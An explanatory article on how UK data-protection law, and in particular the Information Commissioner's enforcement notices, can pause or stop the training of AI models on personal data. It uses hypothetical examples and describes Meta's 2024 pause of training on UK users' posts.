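# Information Commissioner stop-processing orders and pauses of AI training on personal data

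## Personal data in AI training and the UK rules that apply to it

A stop-processing order is a binding order from a data-protection regulator that bans a company from some or all of its handling of personal data. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can issue these orders. They matter for AI because developers train large models on text and images full of information about people. The law exists to protect privacy, but it has already halted some AI training. In 2024 Meta stopped training on its UK users' posts for three months after the ICO asked it to, without an order. Could the same law halt the training of frontier models, the most capable models of the day?

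UK data-protection law covers nearly all of the AI training process. Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and it includes much of what people post in public. Processing is anything a company does with that data, including storing it. The company that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and it is legally responsible for the processing. These terms come from the UK GDPR, the general data-protection law that the UK kept from the EU after Brexit and applies together with the Data Protection Act 2018.

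### One post on its way through a training run

Suppose Tom posts publicly on a social network, "Thinking of my friend Hannah Whitlock, who starts chemotherapy on Monday." The post is personal data about both of them, even if Hannah has never used the network.

A developer unconnected to the network gets the post by web scraping, which uses a program to visit web pages and copy their contents. A network owner that trains its own AI already has the post, just as a chatbot company already has its users' chats. Software then filters out duplicates and spam, and may strip obvious identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses. Tom's sentence contains neither, so it would probably be kept. The ICO (2024) complained in its response to its consultation on generative AI that many organisations focus their compliance work on "personally identifiable information", which is a narrower concept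 than personal data.

In pretraining, the long main stage, the model works through the data set, predicting each next fragment of text, while the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Hannah's name and illness are part of what it learns to predict. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model on smaller sets, such as sample conversations, which can hold personal data too. Developers often keep the data set for later models, and storage is also processing, so the legal duties outlast the training run. (Whether the finished model itself contains personal data is a separate and disputed point.)

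Many developers told the ICO that they never meant to process personal data and that any such processing was incidental. The ICO replied that intention makes no difference. It also treats building a store of scraped data, developing a model and developing an application based on that model as separate purposes, and expects a controller to define each one.

### The legal ground

Every controller needs one of the legal grounds listed in Article 6 of the UK GDPR. There were six when the ICO examined web scraping, and it found five of them unlikely to apply. A scraper has no contract with Tom or Hannah and no legal duty to collect the post. Training a model is not needed to save anyone's life, and it is not an official task of a commercial developer.

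The scraper cannot rely on consent because it has no relationship with Tom or Hannah, and neither could have foreseen this use when Tom wrote the post. People must also be able to withdraw consent, and removing their data may mean training the model again, which is slow and very expensive. A social network that trains on its own users' posts could at least ask Tom, but it could not get Hannah's consent through his account, and withdrawal would still be difficult.

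That leaves legitimate interests, which allows processing without consent unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh the controller's interest. A developer relying on this ground must pass a three-part test.

The purpose test concerns the interest the developer is pursuing. A commercial interest can qualify, but the ICO wants it to be specific. The ICO also warned developers not to assume that innovation benefits society. They should provide evidence of the benefit.

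Processing fails the necessity test if the developer could reasonably achieve the same purpose in a less intrusive way. In January 2024, the ICO's initial view was that most generative AI training probably needed data on the scale that scraping provides. Technology firms agreed, but respondents from the creative industries said developers could license data from publishers who collect it openly. By December, the ICO regarded the question as unsettled. It now expects a developer to explain why other sources are not suitable.

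The balancing test weighs the developer's interest against Hannah's. She does not know that anyone has collected the post, so she cannot object, and the ICO considers this "invisible processing" high-risk. A developer also cannot assume that people expect such use just because the whole industry does it. The ICO concluded that developers may struggle to pass this part of the test. It has pressed them to change their data practices, and ten had done so by October 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

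These rules do not ban AI training on personal data. The test depends on evidence and safeguards, so a regulator can easily find reasons to doubt that a developer meets it, and the developer can often address those doubts with clearer notices, better filtering or a working opt-out.

### Hannah's illness

Data about health, religion, sexuality and some other sensitive matters is special category data. Article 9 of the UK GDPR prohibits processing it unless the controller meets a further condition in addition to having a legal ground. A balancing of interests cannot replace that condition.

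The ICO's *Module 4 processing special category data* includes a condition for data "manifestly made public", but it covers scraped data only if the person the data is about made it public. The developer could argue that this condition applied if Hannah had announced her treatment herself, but Tom disclosed it. The developer cannot obtain explicit consent, for the same reasons it cannot obtain ordinary consent. There is also a condition for research, but Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018 requires the processing to be in the public interest.

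A developer cannot plead ignorance either. The ICO makes an exception only where someone could infer a sensitive fact from the data and the controller does not intend to do so. The exception does not cover Tom's post, which states the fact outright. A large scrape of the web must contain many such sentences, and civil society groups told the ICO they could not see how any developer would meet an Article 9 condition. In principle, this is the hardest of the rules for a developer to satisfy. In December 2024 the ICO reported only that it was scrutinising the issue. It published expectations for model developers on 8 October 2026. Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists special category data among the points on which British and EU guidance differ.

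### Notice, objection and erasure

A controller must tell people what it is doing with their data. Article 13 covers data collected directly from the person, such as what a user tells a social network about himself. Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, including everything a scraper collects. The ICO found in 2024 that many developers using scraped data were not meeting even the basic duties of Article 14. An exception applies where telling people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and a developer that has scraped much of the web is likely to invoke it. A developer that relies on the exception must protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information.

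Hannah also has a right to object to processing that rests on legitimate interests. If she objects, the developer must stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. In practice, companies offer this right through an opt-out form. Hannah has no account, so she cannot use a form that only account holders can reach.

The right to erasure lets a person have data deleted in certain circumstances, such as after a successful objection. A developer can delete a post from a stored data set if it can find the post, but removing the post's influence from a trained model is much harder. Some developers hoped to rely on court rulings about search engines, which also crawl the web. The ICO doubted that the reasoning in those rulings applies to generative AI, because a search engine can delist a result at a person's request, whereas developers' current practices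 make erasure difficult, and because a generative model also creates new material.

### What changed in February 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended several of these rules, and the parts that matter most for training took effect on 5 February 2026. The Act does not declare AI training lawful, and its examples of what may be a legitimate interest (direct marketing, data transfers within a corporate group and network security) do not include training.

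Research is the more promising route for developers. Section 67 of the Act defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific". This includes commercial work, regardless of who funds it, and technological development that can reasonably be described as scientific. The definition appears to give AI companies broad freedom, at least on a first reading.

The Bill's definition of scientific research is similar to language that was already in a recital, an introductory passage to the GDPR which, as the UEA Law School points out, lacked legal force. The House of Lords added a public interest test, and the Commons removed it. The minister then assured the Lords that anything that did not count as scientific research before would not count under the Bill (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A week later the minister went further, telling peers that the provisions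 gave no "blanket approval" for reusing personal data in AI training and that the policy was to allow such reuse only for genuine scientific research (Westminster Brief, *Data (Use and Access) Bill*). Courts consult such statements only where a statute's wording is unclear, but the word "reasonably" in the definition may well be unclear enough.

The ICO's *What is research related processing?* (2026), a draft open for consultation until May 2026, sets four criteria for genuine research. The work should aim at a meaningful improvement that benefits the whole field, follow a systematic method, address a problem whose outcome even experts cannot predict, and produce knowledge that others could use, though publication is not essential.

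A frontier developer has a fair case that its experimental work counts as research. Testing a new training method is systematic and uncertain, and its results could in principle help others. The draft includes a commercial example, a company that studies why its facial recognition software works less well for some groups and uses the findings to train the algorithm. The case for a full production run is weaker. If the developer is mainly applying a known method with more data and computing power, to sell the result, the ICO could answer that the remaining uncertainty is commercial, or that the work only adapts existing technology. The draft counts both against a claim to be doing research. Frontier developers do research and build products in the same run, so the two will be hard to separate, and the draft does not address that case.

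Suppose a developer did win the argument. The table shows what it would gain.

| Rule | Ordinary commercial training | Training that counts as scientific research |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Legitimate interests, with the three-part test | The same, or consent to a whole area of research |
| Reuse of data the developer already holds | The new purpose must be compatible with the old one | Automatically compatible, unless the developer first collected the data by consent |
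| Special category data | Needs an Article 9 condition | The research condition becomes available, if the processing is in the public interest |
| Telling people about reuse of data they supplied | Required | Not required where it would take disproportionate effort |
| Objection and erasure | Both rights apply | Exceptions where the right would seriously impair the research |

The gain is largest for a company with an archive, such as a social network that collected posts years ago so that friends could read them. It would no longer have to argue that AI training is compatible with that purpose, and it might not have to notify each user. Viscount Colville and Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the *Data (Use and Access) Bill* that would have stopped companies from citing the number of people as a reason not to notify them. In the explanatory note, they named AI model developers as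 the companies likely to abuse that reason. The number of people is still a factor in the Act.

A scraper gains less because it collects the data for training in the first place, so it has no earlier purpose to reconcile with training. Under the Act's explicit terms, compatibility does not give either kind of company a legal ground, so the balancing test still applies.

Research status also brings conditions, set out in section 86 of the Act. Except when collecting or anonymising personal data, a company may process it for research only if the research could not otherwise succeed. The section does not settle whether this test applies to each person's data or to the data set as a whole. No model needs Hannah's post in particular, but a developer would reply that it needs the whole data set. Processing also fails the safeguards if it is likely to cause substantial damage or distress to "a data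 subject". Because the wording is singular, one person likely to suffer such harm might be enough, even in a data set covering millions of people.

So the research provisions offer a developer some useful arguments, chiefly about old data and individual notices, and no general protection against the ICO.

### The regulator and the ministers

The ICO regulates both data protection and freedom of information. While these rules were settling, the Information Commission took over its functions on 30 September 2026, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (2026) announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*. Headlines still call the body the ICO. Its powers are the same, but they previously all belonged in law to one person, the Information Commissioner, and now a board decides collectively. The board began work with seven non-executive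 members, an interim chief executive and no permanent chair.

The change came at an awkward time. The last Commissioner, John Edwards, stepped back in February 2026 during a workplace investigation and has since left. On 26 November ministers launched an outside review of the regulator's culture, governance and relationship with its sponsoring department (*Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched*, 2026).

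The ICO is independent, and ministers do not decide its cases, but they do have indirect influence. The government runs the appointments of the ICO's non-executive members, which it defended as common practice for UK regulators in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026). It has also required the ICO to write a code of practice on AI, which courts will have to take into account. The code was unfinished in August 2026, when Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) was published.

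Ministers can also change the rules. The 2025 Act created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, such as responding to emergencies and preventing crime, for which a controller can skip the balancing test. With Parliament's approval, ministers may add to the list if they consider it necessary for certain public objectives, including the country's important economic interests. If they added AI training, developers could skip the balancing test, but Hannah could still object and the rule on health data would still apply.

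## How an enforcement notice stops processing

A stop-processing order is a type of enforcement notice, a binding written order that tells a company to take certain steps, refrain from certain steps, or both. The ICO can issue one under sections 149 to 153 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, but only if the company has broken data-protection law.

### The failure that must come first

Section 149 lists the failures that can justify a notice, which include nearly every data protection failure a developer could commit in training. If a developer had no legal ground for scraping Tom's post, or no Article 9 condition for using information about Hannah's illness, it broke the principles of processing. If it never told them about the scraping, or ignored Hannah's objection, it breached their rights. A notice can also follow a breach of a controller's general duties, such as keeping data secure and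 assessing the risks of high-risk processing in advance, or of the rules on sending data abroad.

The ICO must be satisfied that the company "has failed, or is failing" to follow one of these rules, so an expected future failure is not enough. A developer does not fail to follow them just by announcing that it will train on users' chats next spring. It may still receive a notice before training starts, because collecting and filtering the chats is already processing.

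Ministers can add to the list by regulations that Parliament approves, but they can add only other failures to comply with data-protection law. They could not add the training of a dangerous model, for example.

### An order must remedy the failure

Section 149(6) is the main limit on what the ICO can order. The ICO may impose only requirements that it considers appropriate "for the purpose of remedying the failure". The next subsection lets it impose requirements on bodies that certify companies' data practices "whether or not" those requirements serve that purpose. Parliament could therefore have given the ICO a wider power over controllers, but did not.

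Brackwell AI, an imaginary British company, trains chatbots on scraped text and on its own users' conversations. If its only failure were a privacy notice that never mentions training, the ICO could order it to rewrite the notice, and could probably stop it from training on the conversations until it had done so. A permanent ban would be hard to defend, because a proper notice would fix the failure. If Brackwell had no legal ground for using the conversations at all, the remedy would be to stop using them.

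The ICO's draft *Data protection enforcement procedural guidance*, published on 31 October 2025, explains how the ICO interprets these limits. A requirement should be effective, no more onerous than necessary, and the least onerous option where several would work equally well. The ICO counts a ban on processing among the requirements that could be much more onerous, and says it will carefully consider the effect on the company before imposing one. A developer facing a ban can therefore offer a filter or an opt-out and argue that it would work as well.

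### Damage and distress

Section 150 requires the ICO to state in the notice what the company did wrong and why it thinks so. Before deciding to give the notice, the ICO must consider whether the failure has caused, or is likely to cause, anyone damage or distress.

The ICO must consider harm but does not have to find any. In its draft, the ICO accepts that it may act on little or no evidence of harm if the order is reasonable and proportionate. It counts loss of control over personal data as harm, and it treats small effects on very many people as potentially serious in total. Both points help the ICO in a training case, where most of the people in the data set will never notice any effect. They help less with a ban than with a milder order, because the ICO must weigh the harm against the ban's effect on the company.

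### What the ICO can ban

Section 150(3) allows the ICO to ban all processing of personal data or only a particular kind. The ICO can define that kind by the data, the purpose or manner of the processing, the time when it takes place, or a combination of these.

| Ban defined by | Example | What Brackwell could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a total ban) | All processing of personal data | Very little: even paying staff involves personal data |
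| The data | Any use of conversations with under-18s | Train on everything else |
| The purpose | Training models on users' conversations | Store the conversations and run the chatbot |
| The manner | Collecting personal data by web scraping | Train on data that it licenses |
| The time | Training on conversations before a set date | Resume afterwards |

A total ban would rarely survive section 149(6), since stopping the payroll does nothing to remedy a fault in a training set.

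The ICO's order to Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, is an example of a narrow ban. Serco and the trusts it worked with were using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 staff at 38 sites. In February 2024 the ICO found that they had not shown why they needed biometric data when ID cards or fobs would do, and that they had not offered staff a clear alternative. It gave them three months to stop processing biometric data to monitor attendance, and to destroy any biometric data they had no legal duty to keep. They could keep operating and check attendance by other means.

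Section 151 adds powers for cases about inaccurate data or refused requests for erasure. If the ICO orders a company to erase inaccurate data, it can also order the company to erase opinions based on that data. When a notice requires erasure, the ICO can make the company tell anyone it has passed the data to about the erasure, if that is reasonably practicable. A developer that had shared its training set with other laboratories might have to contact each of them.

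### Journalism, scholarship and art

Section 152 protects journalism and academic, artistic or literary work, which the Act calls the special purposes. The ICO needs a court's permission before it can give a controller an enforcement notice about processing for these purposes, and it has to complete another step before it can ask for that permission.

The ICO must first make a written determination that the company is not processing the data only for the special purposes, or is not processing it with a view to publishing new material of that kind. The company can appeal, and the determination has no effect until any appeals are over. The ICO then applies to a court, which must be satisfied that the ICO has reason to suspect a failure "of substantial public importance" and, unless the case is urgent, that the company has had notice of the application.

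A university group that trains a model for a published study could probably rely on this protection. Brackwell might try to rely on it too, since its researchers also publish papers. The ICO could answer that selling a chatbot is not an academic purpose at all, or that Brackwell is not processing the data only for academic purposes. If the ICO gave the second answer, it would concede that section 152 applies and would have to follow the whole procedure. It could not avoid the procedure by issuing an urgent notice, because urgency changes only the time for compliance.

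### Changing or lifting an order

Under section 153 the ICO can cancel or vary a notice at any time by writing to the company. The company can ask for this only after the time for an appeal has passed, and only on the ground that, because circumstances have changed, it no longer needs to comply with some part of the notice to remedy the failure. The ICO expects to agree only if the change is material and people will not suffer damage or distress as a result. The company can appeal against a refusal.

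A developer under an open-ended ban, such as Brackwell, could build a working opt-out and a better filter, show the ICO the results, and apply to resume training.

The first enforcement notice under the Act was also the first to be varied. In July 2018 the ICO gave it to AggregateIQ, a Canadian data company that had worked for Vote Leave and other campaigns in the 2016 Brexit referendum. The notice barred the company from processing personal data of UK or EU citizens, whether obtained from UK political organisations or elsewhere, for data analytics, political campaigning or any other advertising purpose. AggregateIQ appealed, and in October 2018 the ICO replaced the notice with a narrower one, which required the company to erase certain data about people in the UK once Canadian investigators no longer needed it.

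### What comes before an order

An enforcement notice usually arrives late in a case, and the ICO's draft guidance sets out the earlier stages in detail. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 January 2026, according to the ICO's *Enforcement procedural guidance consultation*. According to Burges Salmon's *ICO's draft enforcement guidance*, a final version was expected later in 2026. Until the ICO adopts one, its November 2018 policy remains the official guidance on enforcement notices. Even under the final guidance, the ICO may depart from its usual approach if it explains why.

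The ICO normally begins by asking for information. If it has concerns, it can accept written assurances from the company instead of opening an investigation, and it expects to publish these and check that the company keeps them. The ICO does not have to find that the company broke the law, so assurances appeal to developers that want to avoid a public ruling on their training data. They also save the ICO the work of an investigation.

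If cooperation is not enough, the ICO can compel it:

- An information notice requires a company to hand over information or documents. The company normally has at least 28 days, or as little as 24 hours if the ICO gives reasons for urgency.
- An assessment notice lets the ICO enter premises, examine documents and equipment, and watch the processing take place. It can also make the company commission a report from an approved expert, which could be useful where the ICO lacks the skills to inspect a training system itself.
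- An interview notice requires an individual to attend and answer questions.

The 2025 Act introduced two of these powers, the interview notice and the expert report. In *Inside the ICO's new enforcement toolkit*, Llewellyn and Hewson advise organisations to pay attention to the expansion. This is good advice, at least for AI, because the reasons for including a data set may not be written down, and an engineer may be the only person who can explain them.

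The ICO can also issue a formal warning that a company's planned processing is likely to break the law. This is its only formal tool against processing that is still planned. A warning is not binding, so the company may go ahead, and the ICO does not usually invite a reply before issuing one. If the company then breaks the law, the ICO may count the ignored warning against it when setting a fine. The company cannot appeal a warning to the tribunal, but it can ask a court for judicial review.

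After a breach, the ICO can issue a reprimand, which records the breach but does not require any action. It can also combine a reprimand with an order, as it did in October 2026, when it gave the Metropolitan Police a reprimand and an enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to a platform called Auror (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*).

The last stage before most orders is a preliminary enforcement notice, which sets out the ICO's provisional findings and the steps it proposes to require. The Act does not require the ICO to give one, but it generally does. The company usually has 21 days to reply in writing, and longer in complex cases or where the proposed order is onerous, so a developer facing a training ban could expect extra time. The company can also ask for a hearing, and the ICO is more likely to agree if the order would affect the company significantly.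 The ICO does not publish the notice and does not usually announce it, but it may do so in the public interest.

### The ordinary timetable

Suppose the ICO decides that Brackwell has no legal ground for training on its users' conversations, and proposes a ban.

Under section 150, the ICO cannot make Brackwell comply before the time for an appeal runs out, which is 28 days from the date it sent the notice. If Brackwell appeals, it does not have to comply until the tribunal decides the case or Brackwell withdraws the appeal.

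The tribunal stage is the hardest to predict. The best guide is the ICO's October 2020 enforcement notice on large-scale use of personal data, which ordered the credit reference agency Experian to change how it used people's data for marketing. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears these appeals, replaced the notice with a much narrower one in February 2023, 28 months later. The ICO appealed to the Upper Tribunal and lost in April 2024. Litigation over the ICO's notices to the facial recognition company Clearview AI began in 2022 and had reached an Upper Tribunal judgment by November 2025 (*Data privacy newsletter November 2025*, 2025). Both companies contested their cases heavily, so a simple appeal might finish much sooner.

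If Brackwell's appeal took as long as Experian's, the timetable would look like this:

| Date | Event | Must Brackwell stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The ICO gives a preliminary enforcement notice | No |
| 22 February 2027 | Brackwell's reply is due | No |
| 6 April 2027 | The ICO gives the enforcement notice | No |
| 4 May 2027 | Brackwell appeals on the last possible day | No |
| August 2029 | The First-tier Tribunal upholds the ban | Yes |

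Brackwell could train several generations of models in that time. It is unclear whether a further appeal would extend the suspension. Section 150 refers only to "an appeal", whereas the rule on special-purposes determinations expressly covers further appeals. This suggests that the suspension ends with the First-tier Tribunal's decision, but the tribunal can suspend the effect of its own decision during a further appeal.

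On appeal, the tribunal can also review the facts. It must allow the appeal or substitute another notice if the ICO got the law wrong or should have used its discretion differently. Brackwell would have to prove its case, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2024 in a case about the pharmacy company Doorstep Dispensaree. But Brackwell could win a narrower order even if the ICO was right about the breach.

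The suspension lifts only Brackwell's duty to obey the notice. If the training was unlawful, it remains unlawful during the appeal, and the ICO can fine Brackwell separately for that breach. A cautious company might stop training anyway, especially if it would otherwise build its next product on data it may have to give up.

### The urgent route

The ICO can avoid most of this delay by stating in the notice that Brackwell must comply urgently and giving its reasons. Section 150(8) then removes both the wait for the appeal period and the suspension on appeal. The company must still have at least 24 hours to comply.

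If Brackwell had started training a model on conversations from a homework app, and early testers were getting children's names and addresses out of it, the ICO could give an urgent notice banning the use of those conversations for three months. It would not normally send a preliminary notice first. If the ICO gave the urgent notice at 10 a.m. on a Monday, Brackwell would have to stop by 10 a.m. on Tuesday. Brackwell could still appeal to the tribunal within 28 days, but the ban would apply in the meantime.

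Brackwell's quickest defence is to apply to the High Court, or to the Court of Session in Scotland. The court can remove the urgency from some or all of the notice, or allow more time, and its decision is final. If it removed the urgency altogether, the ordinary timetable would return, and an appeal to the tribunal would suspend the ban. The Act sets no deadline for the court to decide, so Brackwell might have to stop processing before it got a hearing.

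The Act requires only that the ICO consider urgent compliance necessary and explain why. The ICO's draft sets a stricter test. The ICO must find a breach on the balance of probabilities, and urgent compliance must be reasonably necessary to protect people from serious damage or distress that is happening or likely to happen soon. The ICO is more willing to act urgently when the order is temporary or less onerous, when the company has much more power than the people affected, or when the data concerns children.

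The homework case easily meets that test. An urgent ban on a whole training run because its scraped data includes posts like Tom's would be much harder to justify. The people concerned may have a real grievance, but the ICO would have to show serious harm in the near future, and a general loss of control over old posts is a weak example of that. The urgent power is fast enough to interrupt a training run, but the cases that best fit the ICO's test involve particular data and people.

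### If the company disobeys

Disobeying an enforcement notice can lead to a fine, as the ICO explains in *The infringements of UK GDPR and DPA 2018*. Section 157, *Maximum amount of penalty* (2018), sets the maximum fines, and the ICO says the higher one applies to disobeying a processing ban. According to the ICO, that maximum is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is greater. The percentage applies once turnover passes £437.5 million. If Brackwell had a turnover of £2 billion, it could be fined up to £80 million.

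The fine would not come quickly. The ICO must first announce that it intends to fine the company and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and it generally offers a hearing. It must impose the fine within six months of that announcement, or later if it could not reasonably act sooner, and the company can appeal. When deciding how to respond to disobedience, the ICO considers whether the company gained an advantage, and a finished model would be an obvious one. Even so, a company that valued a few months' lead at more than 4% of its turnover might be tempted to keep processing the data and pay the fine.

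Disobeying an enforcement notice was an offence under the Data Protection Act 1998, but it is not one under the 2018 Act. The present offences protect investigations. A company commits one if it knowingly or recklessly gives false information in reply to an information notice, or if it destroys or hides material that the ICO has demanded. The ICO can also ask a court to order a company to answer an information notice. The only sanction in the draft guidance for disobeying an enforcement notice is a fine.

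The ICO does not always take further action when an organisation fails to comply with an enforcement notice. In June 2019 it served two notices on the Metropolitan Police, one of them over the force's failure to answer people's requests for their own data. More than a year later the force had 662 requests outstanding, 280 of them overdue, and the ICO had taken no further action, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police failed to clear backlog of subject access requests*. A private company cannot count on the same leniency, because the ICO is generally reluctant to fine public bodies.

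The ICO does fine technology companies for their original breaches of the law. Reddit, for example, must pay £14.47 million for failing to protect children's data after withdrawing its appeal (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). But a penalty notice only requires payment, so the ICO also needs an enforcement notice to make a company stop processing.

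### An order from a court

Hannah can apply to a court without waiting for the ICO. Under section 167, *Compliance orders* (2018), the court can order a controller to take or refrain from taking particular steps if it is satisfied that the controller has infringed her rights under data-protection law. The order must be for the purpose of securing compliance.

Hannah might ask the court to make the developer delete Tom's post from its data set and leave it out of future training. She would have a good chance if the developer had ignored a valid objection. The court would be unlikely to use its discretion to halt the whole training run, because that would stop the processing of millions of people's data to protect one person's, when the developer could remove hers instead. Hannah would also have to fund the case, and she would risk paying the developer's costs if she lost.

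If she did win, her order would be stronger than an ordinary ICO notice. An appeal would not suspend it automatically; the developer would have to persuade a court to suspend it. Disobeying it would be contempt of court, for which a judge can fine a company, seize its assets or send its directors to prison.

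## Meta's pause of UK training, June to September 2024

In June 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, postponed its plan to train AI on UK users' public posts because the ICO had asked it to. The Irish regulator had made a similar request for the EU. Three months later Meta announced that it would go ahead in the UK, with a simpler way for users to object.

### The plan and the first complaints

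On 22 May 2024 Meta began notifying users in the UK and the rest of Europe that it would use content they had shared publicly to develop its AI. The content was for its Llama foundation models and products that run on them, chiefly the Meta AI assistant. Meta said in *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe* that it was working to launch these products in the region by the end of the year. It cited legitimate interests as its legal basis, so users who did not want their content used had to object.

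Meta argued that a model has to learn from local posts to understand local language and culture. It also had a commercial motive. The BBC's *Plans to use Facebook and Instagram posts to train AI criticised* reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in February that the company's "unique data" would be key to its AI plans, and that it had access to hundreds of billions of public images and tens of billions of public videos. Meta was already using public posts from other countries.

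Meta's new privacy policy was due to take effect on 26 June, and training could start from then. Meta planned to use adults' public posts, comments, photos, captions and Stories. It excluded private messages with friends and family, and anything from the accounts of under-18s.

These exclusions depended on whose account it was and who could see the post, not on whom the post was about. If Tom had written publicly on Facebook about Hannah's chemotherapy, Meta could have used the post, even though Hannah has no account. Meta said it might still use information about people who had objected or never joined if another user mentioned them or posted their picture. The plan would apparently also have covered a parent's public photo of a child.

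On 6 June noyb, a European privacy group, complained to the regulators of 11 countries. The UK is not on the list in *NOYB lodges 11 EU Complaints About How Personal Data will be Used* (Harte, 2024). Max Schrems, noyb's co-founder, said Meta should ask for permission rather than make users "beg to be excluded". Other critics disliked the objection form, which required people to explain how the processing would affect them.

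Meta defended the plan on 10 June in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024). The company said it had sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails, and that its form was only three clicks away. It added that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data.

### The pause of 14 June

Four days later Meta paused the plan. It said that the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, had asked for a delay on behalf of regulators across Europe. Meta had told the DPC about the plan in March. The DPC (2025) later said that it had found several problems with the plan and passed on its concerns. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) described the pause as an order, but on the day it was announced the DPC (2024) welcomed a "decision by Meta" that followed "intensive engagement".

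Meta dealt with the UK in one sentence at the end of its announcement, saying the delay would also let it address "specific requests" from the ICO. The ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) claimed a larger role for the regulator. In it, Stephen Almond, the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk, said Meta had responded to "our request to pause and review" the plan, after the ICO passed on concerns from UK users.

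The ICO's request probably made a difference, but it came when Meta could most easily agree, and it might not have worked without the Irish request. Meta had planned a single rollout for Europe and was already stopping in the EU, so stopping in the UK as well was a small further step. But Meta was able to treat the UK separately, since it resumed there in September and left the EU pause in place until 2025. It therefore had no need to stop in the UK in June unless the ICO's view mattered to it.

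The correspondence might settle the point, but the ICO has refused to release it. In a freedom-of-information reply of 3 July, the ICO (2024) said it had been discussing the legal ground for AI training with OpenAI, Google and Meta. It had written to OpenAI and Google in June 2023 to ask for information, whereas Meta had come forward unprompted. On 12 July the ICO (2024) confirmed that it held letters about the pause but refused to release them, because section 132 of the Data Protection Act 2018 bars its staff from disclosing companies' confidential information without lawful authority. In October the ICO (2024) refused a wider request that also covered minutes of meetings, adding that companies would be less candid with it if they expected it to publish their exchanges. That worry is reasonable, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what the ICO asked for and how much of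 it Meta conceded.

Meta postponed training on UK posts before it had begun, although people usually call this a pause. In June it spoke of dealing with the ICO's requests "ahead of starting the training". An order would have been difficult at that stage because the ICO cannot issue one over an expected failure to comply. It could have argued that Meta's notices and objection form already broke the transparency rules, but it would then have had to defend that finding on appeal, probably while the order was suspended. The ICO instead asked Meta to wait, and Meta agreed 12 days before the planned start.

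### The resumption of 13 September

On 13 September, exactly 13 weeks after the pause, Meta said it would begin training on UK users' content "over the coming months". Meta's *Building AI Technology for the UK in a Responsible and Transparent Way* (2024) promised in-app notices to adults from the following week. The plan was largely the same as before:

| | Plan in May and June | Plan in September |
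|---|---|---|
| Content used | Adults' public posts, comments, photos and captions | The same |
| Content excluded | Private messages with friends and family; accounts of under-18s | The same |
| Legal ground | Legitimate interests | The same |
| How to refuse | An objection form that asked for reasons | A simpler, more prominent form |
| Time to object before training | Five weeks, from 22 May to 26 June | Longer, according to the ICO; neither side gave a length |

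The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, mistakenly said at the time that Meta had expanded the plan to include comments. Both the BBC and Fratta had already listed comments in June.

Meta promised to honour the objections it had already received and said it would not contact those users again. It also said people could reach the objection form "at any time". However, Meta had said it would apply objections only going forward, so they are most effective when made before training starts.

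It is hard to confirm that users had longer to object. Meta's announcement gave no start date. Meta spoke of training in the coming months, while the ICO expected it in the coming weeks. On 8 October, delli Santi (2024), who works for the Open Rights Group, wrote in *The ICO is leaving an AI enforcement gap in the UK* that Meta had already resumed. Delli Santi may have meant only that the pause was over. If training had in fact restarted, users who first heard of the plan from the September notices had about three weeks to object, compared with the original five. Only people who had seen the notices in May and could still object over the summer would have had longer.

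Meta and the ICO also described the legal position differently. Meta welcomed "the ICO's guidance supporting Meta's implementation" of legitimate interests, which a casual reader could mistake for official clearance. The ICO (2024) said the same day that it "has not provided regulatory approval", that Meta was responsible for showing that it complied with the law, and that it would monitor what happened. The ICO had not yet published its warning about the balancing test, which concerned scraped data. Meta was in a better position than a scraper because it could notify its own users and offer them a form.

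### The Open Rights Group complaint

In mid-July, while the pause was in force, the Open Rights Group complained to the ICO on behalf of five people who used Meta's services. The group wanted a binding order because nothing in law prevented Meta from resuming at any time. Open Rights Group (2024) asked the ICO to halt the training urgently, investigate fully, and prohibit the use of personal data for undefined "artificial intelligence technology" without opt-in consent. It also suggested a fine and a formal warning.

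The most detailed evidence in the complaint concerned the objection form. Fratta had counted three clicks, but the group counted 11 steps for someone who started from Meta's email. The link in the email already identified the user, yet it led to a login page. Logging in took the user to the news feed, so they had to return to the email and click the link again. The form then asked for the user's reasons for objecting, as well as their country and email address, which Meta already knew.

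One complainant gave reasons in generic wording, and Meta approved the objection within 50 seconds. The group concluded that nobody was reviewing the reasons and that Meta asked for them to put people off. The group is very likely right that nobody was reviewing them. Meta's motive is harder to prove, because the law allows a company to ask for grounds relating to the person's situation. But a company that approves every objection has no use for the reasons, and the group knew of no objection that Meta had refused.

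The legal arguments would have applied even if the form had been perfect. Meta's new privacy policy, 127 pages when printed, listed developing "artificial intelligence technology" as an interest. The group objected that this is a means and not a purpose, since the same words would cover a photo filter, a credit score or a military drone. Meta could reply that its public announcements were more specific and named Llama and Meta AI. The group answered that the policy was the legally relevant document and contained no such limit. The ICO has since taken a similar view in general terms.

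The balancing test also considers what users could have expected. Facebook had posts going back to 2007 from people who had joined to keep up with friends. Some had since abandoned their accounts and might never see a notice. This weighs against Meta, though a company can partly fix the problem by giving people a clear warning and time to react.

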